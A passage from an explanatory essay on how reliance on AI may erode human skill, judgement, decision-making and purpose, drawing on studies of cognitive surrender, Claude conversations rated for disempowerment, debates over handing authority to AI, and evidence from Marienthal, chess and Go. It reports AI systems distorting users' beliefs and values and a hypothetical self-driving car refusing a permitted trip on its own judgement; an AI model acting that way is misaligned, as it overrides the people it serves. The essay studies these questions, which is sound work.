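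One objection is that people will put the time they save into something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total capability rose modestly when AI could do only one of them and people spent all the freed time on the other, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both. As with jobs, the outcome depends on whether there is always another skill at which AI is still poor.

The loop might also be weaker in a population than in one person. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), two stable states and hysteresis appear only if skill loss encourages adoption more than crowding discourages it. Differences between people weaken the feedback further. When heavy users lose skill, the average falls, but people who work unaided keep their skills and have no new reason to switch. A society could then split into a skilled group and a dependent one, which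 an average score would hide. In Krakauer's population model, by contrast, the tool becomes more reliable as more people depend on it, so learning the skill is worthwhile only if many others learn it too, and everyone can get stuck in dependence.

In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) show that the results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. They model reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge, and let AI change how each develops and supports the other. Both abilities settle at a higher level if AI is assumed to strengthen any one of these links, and at a lower level if it is assumed to weaken one. In one version of the model, the stable state disappears. They don't present this as a forecast, and they call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

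### How an experiment could find hysteresis

Krakauer proposes a direct test that would raise people's access to AI in steps and then lower it. A firm might give programmers an AI assistant one day a week, then two, up to all five, and then reduce their access in the same steps. At each level, they would regularly take a test without the assistant. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes tracking the change in such "AI-off" scores over time. If there is hysteresis, programmers with access three days a week will score lower while access is being reduced than they did at the same level while it was being increased.

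The programmers would have to decide for themselves how much to delegate on the days they had the assistant. If the firm fixed the amount, their skill could not affect how much they delegated, and the trap could not appear. The firm would also have to choose the test tasks at random. Huang and Vishnoi point out that people choose which tasks to do unaided, so their everyday unaided work is a biased sample of what they can do.

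The hardest part of the experiment is telling hysteresis from slow recovery. A programmer who needs six months to get back into practice will also score lower for a while as AI use is reduced than at the same levels on the way up. If AI use is held at three days a week, someone recovering slowly will keep improving, while someone in a stable dependent state will not. Each step would have to last long enough to show this difference, so the experiment could take years. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial could not have settled the matter, because it removed the AI completely, and Krakauer's model predicts recovery at that point anyway.

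A quicker test would compare two groups, one that learns a new programming language with AI and one that learns it without. Both would then have the same access to AI for a year or two. If the gap in their unaided scores closed, that would be evidence against the idea of two lasting states, at least at that level of access. If the gap stayed open and the group that started with AI also kept delegating more, that would be the first real evidence for the models. Krakauer notes that no study has yet measured competence, reliance and the effect of removing the tool in the same system.

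## How deciding, and not only doing, passes to AI

The models of skill and delegation treat work as a set of tasks that people either do or hand over. But the tax adviser who lets an AI system draft her letters has two other jobs. She judges each draft before it goes out, and she works out with the client what the advice should achieve, such as selling the family shop or keeping it for a daughter. She can hand over these jobs too, first by no longer reading the drafts closely, and later by asking the system what the client ought to want and passing on the answer.

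Each thing she gives up makes the next easier to give up. Once she no longer writes letters, she gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out, so reading drafts seems like a chore that rarely changes anything. She also learns what each plan would cost the client by judging drafts. If she stops, the AI's view on whether to keep the shop will start to seem better informed than hers, and may in fact be better informed.

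The steps can come in a different order, and one need not lead to the next. A newspaper editor may write nothing for years and still judge other people's writing well. A courier who follows an app does all the driving while the app chooses the destinations. So people could hand most of their work to AI and still judge the results and set the goals. Most of the evidence on whether people keep these roles is about judging.

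### Whether people check the answers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. For each example, the workers reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI made that thinking easier or harder. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. The analysis controlled for the type of task and for differences between workers, such as age and occupation.

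Many of these workers no longer did a task themselves but still judged the result. They described spending less effort producing material and more checking facts and fitting the AI's output into the rest of their work. Those who didn't check gave several reasons, including lack of time and not knowing the field well enough to improve on the answer. The second reason would become more common if people lost skills.

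The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and it can't show that trust causes carelessness. Workers may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, which needed little checking. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers work, notes that people reviewed answers more thoroughly when they thought more was at stake. That is sensible, but it may cause problems later. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument that routine cases give people the practice in judgement they need for the exceptions. A lawyer who approves 200 standard leases without reading them may miss an unusual clause in the next one.

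In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people accept wrong answers from an AI. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own judgement. In their three main experiments, almost 1,300 participants answered seven short puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

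Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, a third of the participants had no chatbot, and the rest consulted it on about half of the puzzles. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

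| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed wrong advice after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 80% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 58% |

Across all the experiments, when people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 73 percent of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

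These percentages overstate how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants may have already decided on 10 cents and asked only for confirmation. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. But that figure includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger on the puzzles where they did.

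Trusting the chatbot was also fairly reasonable, since nobody had told the participants that it would mislead them. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. The 58 percent who followed wrong advice despite rewards and feedback are more worrying, but each of them faced only about three puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, so they had little chance to learn that it was unreliable.

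The effect on confidence may matter more in the long run. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People usually check an answer because they doubt it, so a tool that removes doubt without removing errors makes it easier for them to stop judging for themselves. People were less likely to follow wrong advice if they scored higher on a short intelligence test, and more likely to if they had more trust in AI.

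### The personal decisions people bring to chatbots

Puzzles like these have a right answer, and little depends on them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied decisions that matter more to people, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

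A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had language models rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems. Severe potential for distorted value judgements means the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI. Severe potential for distorted actions means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

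Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

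Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to their actions in 0.018 percent, but no signs of harm to their value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a rater who always chose "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases.

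In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were sending ratings.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by how things turn out for people, not by what they remain able to do, which excludes much of what the fadeout scenario is about. They don't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering for someone who has GPS. By the same reasoning, someone could let an AI make every decision and not be disempowered, provided that the AI got its facts right and served their values. The study is therefore better evidence about error and manipulation than about contented dependence. It does suggest that in late 2025 very few people were handing over decisions across their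 whole lives, at least in conversations with Claude.

### When the goal passes to the machine

Krakauer gives a formal condition for people to lose the choice of goals. He divides the work of any agent, human or machine, into memory, operations and policy. Operations are the steps that change something, and policy means choosing the next step and the goal it serves. In his terms, whoever holds the policy is the agent, and the other party is its instrument. The role passes to the tool when

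$$H(G) > 0, \quad c_t^M \ge c_h^M, \quad c_t^O \ge c_h^O, \quad c_t^\Pi > c_h^\Pi$$

Here $H(G)$ measures the person's uncertainty about the goal $G$, and is zero if they know exactly what to aim for. Each $c$ is a capacity of the tool ($t$) or the human ($h$) for memory ($M$), operations ($O$) or policy ($\Pi$). The person must therefore be unsure what to aim for, and the tool must be at least as good as the person at remembering and doing, and better at choosing. Krakauer argues that letting the tool choose is then the fastest way to reach the goal.

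A man with back pain who has decided on an operation needs only a good surgeon. If he can't decide between surgery, exercise and a less physical job, a system that knows far more about backs could settle the matter faster than he could. People who stop doing and judging things themselves will probably fall further behind such systems and be less certain what to aim for, so they may also let the systems choose their goals.

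Krakauer thinks this transfer would be hard to reverse, because a person taking the role back would have to rebuild the tool's model in their own head. In his equations, the highest competence a person can reach is multiplied by $1/(1 + m/B)$, where $m$ is the size of that model and $B$ is how much the person can learn. If $m$ is 99 times $B$, the highest competence falls to one percent of what it would otherwise be.

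The result depends on what counts as success. Krakauer's condition identifies the fastest arrangement, which people have a reason to adopt only if they want speed or competitors force it on them. The condition also treats the goal as a fact that a good enough predictor could discover. This is partly true of the man's back, but people settle whether they want children partly by deciding. People also don't have to match an expert before taking a decision back. A client can dismiss a lawyer without learning the law, as long as the client will accept a worse result.

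In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook argues that once AI makes better choices, people can either assert themselves and do worse or obey and do better, and he doubts that they will accept worse results. He imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take someone to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. The passenger gave up only the driving, but the car now decides whether to go. Airlines also cancel flights in storms, but passengers can still take a train. They would lose much more freedom if every form of transport applied the same rule.

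Krook expects institutions to complete the process by resisting human decisions once machines make better ones. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the life of someone it considers incapable. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under one while touring the world. The comparison is weak for the early stages, because a court imposed the arrangement on Spears, whereas someone who takes an AI's advice can usually stop. It fits better if employers or insurers begin to penalise people for deciding for themselves. Krook cites data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and an insurer might use such data to justify charging extra for driving by hand. But he does not show that institutions have begun to penalise human decisions on a large scale.

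In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who act and bear responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm. People are normally both. Danaher argues that robots and AI could make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and so reduce them to patients who receive outcomes they did not bring about. His account fits the fadeout scenario better than Krook's because it applies even when people get everything they want and nobody controls or penalizes them. But receiving more from machines doesn't by itself make people do less. Someone who could never write software can now have an AI build a program for their choir, and so be responsible for a project they could not have undertaken before.

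### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies were already publicly divided over whether people should hand authority to AI when Axios reported on the dispute on 25 November. As Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters cite self-driving cars as an example.

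Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give humans orders. But he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

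Executives at rival companies had already rejected the idea of a handover. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that the idea of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good. Elon Musk has long expected people to become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, and has backed technology to augment human brains to help people keep an advantage.

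Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, Axios had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will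 to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly oppose handing society over to AI. Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car, but much less clear for other work. A system that allocated intensive-care beds from start to finish would also decide who gets treated first. Leading a research group includes choosing what to study. If AI did enough of this work, it could decide many public questions without anyone having put it in government. Wang and Altman face the same difficulty, because their companies also build systems that take on more and more work.

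Democratic control also requires officials who can judge what they are approving. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament could keep its legal power over a financial system that none of its members understood, but would have little basis for using that power.

### When following advice is a free choice

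One objection to this argument is that people have always relied on experts. A patient who takes a cardiologist's advice has not given up her agency, since finding a good adviser is one of the best ways to get what she wants. Sharma and colleagues largely agree, saying that deference is not disempowering in itself and that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate. They add that doctors control both the treatment options and much of what patients understand about their own health, which is partly why medical ethics puts so much weight on patients' autonomy.

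Suppose a surgeon advises a hiker to have her knee replaced. The decision is still hers if she has told the surgeon what she wants the knee for, has some reason to trust the advice, and could refuse and still get care. She should also be able to tell afterwards whether the operation helped. None of this requires her to know how to replace a knee. People can therefore hand over a lot of work without losing agency, as long as they keep choosing the goals and judging the results.

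AI advice can meet the same conditions, sometimes more easily. A chatbot will answer her questions for as long as she likes, and a second opinion costs almost nothing. But a second chatbot may have been trained on much the same material and make the same mistake. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiment also felt more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was wrong half the time.

Relying on one adviser for everything can also take decisions away from a person. The hiker asks her surgeon about her knee, an accountant about her savings and her sister about moving to the mountains. If their advice conflicts, she has to decide what matters most. When she asks one AI system about all three instead, it can resolve the conflicts for her before she notices them. If millions of people do the same, the companies that own the systems also gain influence. Saeri and colleagues give an example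 in which people increasingly leave decisions to tools owned by two companies. The system is choosing the hiker's goals if she asks it what to care about and has no view of her own, but she is still taking advice if she tells it what she cares about and compares its answer with her own view.

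## Why being outperformed could take away purpose

People can keep every decision that matters to them and still lose their reasons to act. Suppose the hiker tells her AI system that she cares about a mountain path that she and other volunteers repair every spring. The system sends machines, which do the repairs better and finish in an afternoon. She has the path she wanted, but the volunteers no longer have repairs to do. Whether that is a loss depends on what they were getting out of the work.

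### What the volunteers stand to lose

The village needed them because rain would have washed the path away. Being needed depends on being useful, not on being the best. The hiker can be the slowest wall-builder in the group and still be needed if there is more wall than the others can mend. As with wages, that need ends once cheap machines can mend every path in the valley.

Rebuilding a dry-stone wall is also difficult, and she is proud of having learned to do it. Achievement depends on the difficulty and on doing the work oneself, so it doesn't require being the best either. Most people who finish a marathon had no chance of winning. But part of her pride comes from holding up a path that people use, and she loses that part when the machines arrive.

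A wall-builder's standing in her village depends on comparison, mostly with other people. A machine doesn't compete with her for her neighbours' respect, though they may respect wall-building less once nobody needs a wall-builder. The work also gives her week structure, because people expect her at eight on Saturday. She gets that structure just by taking part, and could get it equally well from a choir.

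### Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI development went well and human effort no longer served any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two stages.

Under *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do some things themselves, such as running to stay healthy or studying Italian to talk to Italians. Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem. He proposes a culture of leisure in which people learn to enjoy hobbies, art, nature, sport and conversation. Under *deep redundancy*, even the effort people choose to make has no practical point. For example, tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and an AI system puts knowledge of Italian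 directly into their brains.

Hammerton expects many readers to give such a remote problem a low priority. But redundancy can grow one activity at a time, even without brain editing. Someone with a good translation app, for example, already has less practical reason to learn Italian.

The Independent describes Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy as "five rings of defence". Pleasure would survive, though philosophers dispute whether pleasure is enough. Experience could become richer, since enhanced minds might find new delight in natural beauty or quantum physics. People could still become absorbed in activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also adopt an *artificial purpose*, a goal they take up to have something to strive for, as climbers do with Everest. The last ring is *sociocultural entanglement*, meaning things whose value depends on who does them, such as caring for a loved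 one or making a gift by hand.

The village could create an artificial purpose by banning the path machines. The hiker would then have a real wall to build, but she would know that the ban could end whenever enough people got tired of it. Entanglement, where someone wants something from a particular person, is a more durable source of purpose. A machine can knit a better scarf than the hiker's grandmother can, but someone who wants a scarf made by her grandmother still needs her grandmother to make it. That lasts only as long as people keep wanting things from one another, and a patient, funny AI companion might make them want less from each other.

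Some philosophers would say that none of this replaces making a difference. Hammerton cites a theory by Thaddeus Metz that a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough, and that people in his utopia would have more chances to do so than people have now. Hammerton objects that Bostrom offers one plausible theory of meaning without defending it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh intense pleasure against lost meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

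### The achievement gap

Work could lose much of its meaning long before anyone can edit a brain. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that automation creates *achievement gaps*, parts of work where people could once achieve something but no longer can. They name four things that make an achievement greater: the value of the result, how much the person caused it rather than getting lucky, how much effort or training it took, and how freely they chose it.

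In their view, automation lowers the first three even for people who keep their jobs. If engineers design a car and machines build it, the engineers' achievement is mostly intact. Workers who used to build cars and now maintain the robots are more like a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary to the show but don't perform in it. If an algorithm designs the car and people assemble it as instructed, the algorithm does the creative part of the work. Even the engineers lose something when they rely on a machine-learning system that finds solutions they did not foresee.

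Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that the thesis could mean two things. Automation might remove some achievements, which is easy to accept, or it might leave people with fewer achievements overall. The second claim is true only if automation destroys more opportunities for achievement than it creates, and Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not shown that. For example, an engineer who no longer does routine calculations might design a bridge she would never have had time for. Scripter also doubts one of their main examples, the warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm, because collecting parcels was never much of an achievement. The worker's loss is better described as a loss of autonomy.

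The objection is strong while AI does only part of the work, but it weakens as AI takes over more, because new achievements require tasks where a person's contribution still matters. Scripter reports an argument by Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther that full automation would also create "striving gaps". A researcher who knows that a machine will cure a disease first, whatever she does, could still enjoy studying it but couldn't sincerely set out to cure it.

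### Danaher's case for giving up work

In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, which summarizes his 2019 book, Danaher argues that work is "bad for most people most of the time", often in ways they don't notice, and that society should hasten human obsolescence in the workplace. He explains in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia*, from the FUTURES Podcast, that by obsolescence he means people's activities becoming less significant, and that he doesn't expect people to die out. He sees the danger in automating life outside work, which could undermine achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand.

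Danaher considers two ways to limit that danger. People could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, but the Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects this because it would make them too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue their goals in worlds that machines create and maintain, though he admits that this looks like giving up at first glance. His proposal amounts to applying Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose to a whole society.

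His case against work is strongest for dull or dangerous jobs that people take because they have to. But even a bad job can provide things that nobody replaces when the job disappears.

### What happened when the factory closed

The textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal was a bad place to work by most standards. The machines were deafening, and the local doctor said that 90 percent of the workers had once been potential tuberculosis cases. Adults' health improved for a while after the mill closed in 1929. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes the closure's other effects. The research team studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three quarters of its families, according to *The Marienthal Study* by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria.

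The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent in two years, although the library had stopped charging and had recently taken over another village's books. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent, despite a special rate for the unemployed. Nobody cleared the weeds that covered the paths in the park.

The researchers asked people to write down what they did each hour. Many men found this difficult, and one wrote for the end of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around." Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning idle and 41 the afternoon, mostly sitting at home or standing about in the street. Jahoda and her colleagues called this leisure "a tragic gift". They thought men with nothing but free time were less likely to plan it than men with only a few free hours, because they could always do things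 later.

Women were "merely unpaid", in the book's phrase, because they still had households to run. They cooked, mended clothes and made the money last, and they kept their sense of time much better than the men did. This suggests that being needed can give a person's day structure even without a wage. But many of the women wanted the factory back because they missed being around other people as well as the money, even though they had often done housework late into the night after a full shift.

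Marienthal is a weak guide to a comfortable future because its villagers were desperately poor. Their incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages. Of 41 families who kept food diaries, 69 percent ate meat at most once a week, and some villagers ate cats. Poverty may explain much of their apathy. The villagers also kept up memberships that saved them money, such as the cycling club, which helped them with insurance, so they could still look after their interests.

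### What employment supplies besides pay

Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides money, mostly without anyone intending it: a time structure, social contact, status, activity and collective purpose (the sense of being useful to other people). She thought hobbies and volunteering could supply them too, but rarely enough of them. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pooling 106 studies. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people fell short of employed people, in standard deviations.

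| What a job supplies | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no significant gap reported |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

Retired people feel less useful and see fewer people than those with jobs, but they keep almost all of their status. The shame therefore seems to come from being unemployed rather than from simply not having a job. In 2014, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb drew the same conclusion from German survey data, in which unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after.

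If nobody had a job, the shame might disappear, but the gaps in contact, activity and purpose might remain. However, retired people are older and more often ill or widowed, which could explain part of those gaps. They also keep the respect they earned earlier, as a retired nurse does among her neighbours, whereas someone who never had a job would have no career to be respected for.

Homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the five, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gap. Paul and colleagues suggest that many homemakers are on parental leave and still feel attached to their jobs. Another explanation is that their families need them, as in Marienthal.

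Of the five, collective purpose correlated most strongly with mental health, at 0.31. When Paul and colleagues analysed all five alongside money, money had the strongest link and collective purpose the second strongest, and the six together accounted for 19 percent of the differences in mental health. Depression can also make people feel useless, so these figures don't show whether a lack of purpose worsens mental health or results from it.

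Whether later generations would adapt depends on where these needs come from. Stephen Downes, an essayist in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Work Quake*, expects no lasting problem with self-worth, because people who grow up surrounded by AI will find new ways to be effective. Jahoda's theory partly supports him. She thought people struggle to organise free time because schools and employers have organised their time since early childhood, and a child raised without either might never come to depend on that structure. But she also thought the needs themselves were deep-seated and existed in pre-modern societies too. No generation has yet grown up without expecting to work, so the evidence can't settle the question.

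### Work compared with the same money

To separate the effect of work from that of pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. One group worked about three days a week for two months, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and tallying their neighbours' activities. A second group received the same pay just for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee.

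Compared with the third group, the workers gained 0.21 on a standardised index of well-being that covered measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The group that received only the money gained 0.06, which chance could explain. After eight weeks, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these workers would have turned down an easier activity that paid about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings.

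The workers felt more valuable to their families than the second group did. Both groups brought home the same amount of money, so the difference seems to come from having earned it. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that companionship or usefulness to the community explained the benefit. They warn against applying the result elsewhere, because these refugees had no legal right to work and spent about eight hours a day on naps, sitting idle and other leisure.

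The researchers had invented the job, so the result offers some hope that artificial work can give people purpose. But nobody told the refugees that a machine could have done the counting, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have felt as valuable if they had known their effort made no difference.

A second experiment took place in Marienthal itself, where the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed person in the surrounding municipality from 2020 to 2024. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose who in each pair would start four months earlier. During those four months, the early starters scored 0.68 on a 0-to-1 index of Jahoda's benefits, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting.

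The early starters also had about 390 euros more a month, and the index includes financial strain. Without financial strain, the average gain would be about 0.09 instead of 0.11, so most of the gain didn't come directly from money. The extra income could still have contributed indirectly, for instance by letting people go out more. The gains in purpose and time structure were too small to distinguish from chance, but only about 20 people in each group answered these questions.

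### Money without the need to work

Recent trials of cash payments have mostly tested whether people can get by, so we can learn little from them about how people would live without work. The New Atlantis' *The Big Drift* describes two of them. Finland paid a basic income to a group of unemployed people in 2017 and 2018, and they reported better well-being but were not significantly more likely to find work. In Boulder, Colorado, monthly payments in 2024 and 2025 reduced food insecurity and distress, again without a significant effect on employment. Most of the Boulder recipients already had jobs. Payments in both places were also temporary, so recipients could not plan their lives around them.

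Lottery winners are a closer comparison, because a large prize can last a lifetime. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between five and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But another Swedish study, by Cesarini and colleagues, found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about one percent of the prize. Most of these winners had become richer but still had jobs.

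Even winners who stop working live among people who still work. One who quits at 40 may be lonely on a Tuesday afternoon because her friends are at the office, and that problem would disappear if nobody had to work. But those friends also envy her and need her to look after their children when school closes early.

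## What happened in fields where machines already do better

Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost thirty years and Go players for about ten. Mathematicians and programmers have only recently begun to. Their experience can show whether people keep trying at something after a machine has become better at it. It can't show what life would be like if nobody were needed for anything, because all of them, like the lottery winners, live in a society that still runs on human work.

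### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Today a program on an ordinary phone can beat any human player. Being outperformed did not make people give up chess. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of them are probably inactive. The boom owed a lot to the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. Chess programs may have helped too, because broadcasts can use them to show who is winning, so weak players can follow games between grandmasters.

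There is also no sign that top players have lost skill. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared moves from more than 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014 with a chess program's choices, and found that players had improved. Much of that improvement came before strong programs existed, so programs can't explain all of it. But tournament rules ban computer help during a game, so players have to keep practising to keep winning.

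Some events have dropped that rule. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people could consult computers, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary PCs won an online tournament of this kind in which grandmasters also competed. For some years, a person working with a program could play better than the program alone, but programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. Someone who wanted only the best moves would have no reason to ask a grandmaster, but far more people watch grandmasters than watch programs play each other.

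### Why Lee Sedol stopped

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Lee retired in November 2019. "I've realized that I'm not at the top," he told the news agency Yonhap, adding that this would be true even if he became number one again (CNN, 2019). He also had reasons unrelated to AI. According to Futurism, he had left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan.

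Lee later gave a different explanation of what AI had taken from him. In his memoir, according to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he describes Go after AlphaGo as a game with "a predetermined answer" and asks what a professional is for in such a game. In a February 2026 interview for MIT Technology Review, he told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key is not art. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces Kim's interviews with Lee and other leading players.

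Very few players ever had a chance of being the best in the world, so losing that chance to machines hardly affects anyone but champions. A separate loss affects anyone who hoped to discover something about the game, because a program can now check every new idea in seconds and has often already found a better one.

Lee has since become more positive. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after his matches. In March 2026 he spoke of "an era of collaboration", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. But he made the first remark on Google's own website and the second at an AI startup's event. In a bleaker 2024 interview, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he said that losing to AI had felt like his entire world collapsing and that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing.

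### The players who stayed

The Go professionals who kept playing got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. If the chance was 55 percent after KataGo's move and 52 percent after the human's, the human move scored 97 out of 100. The scores changed little from 1950 through 2015, then rose sharply.

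Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues found that the first move in each game to produce a sequence nobody in their records had played before began to come earlier. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than they used to and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Over a player's first 30 moves, a gain of 0.6 points a move adds about 18 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved.

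TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data show AI had only a minimal effect on human performance.

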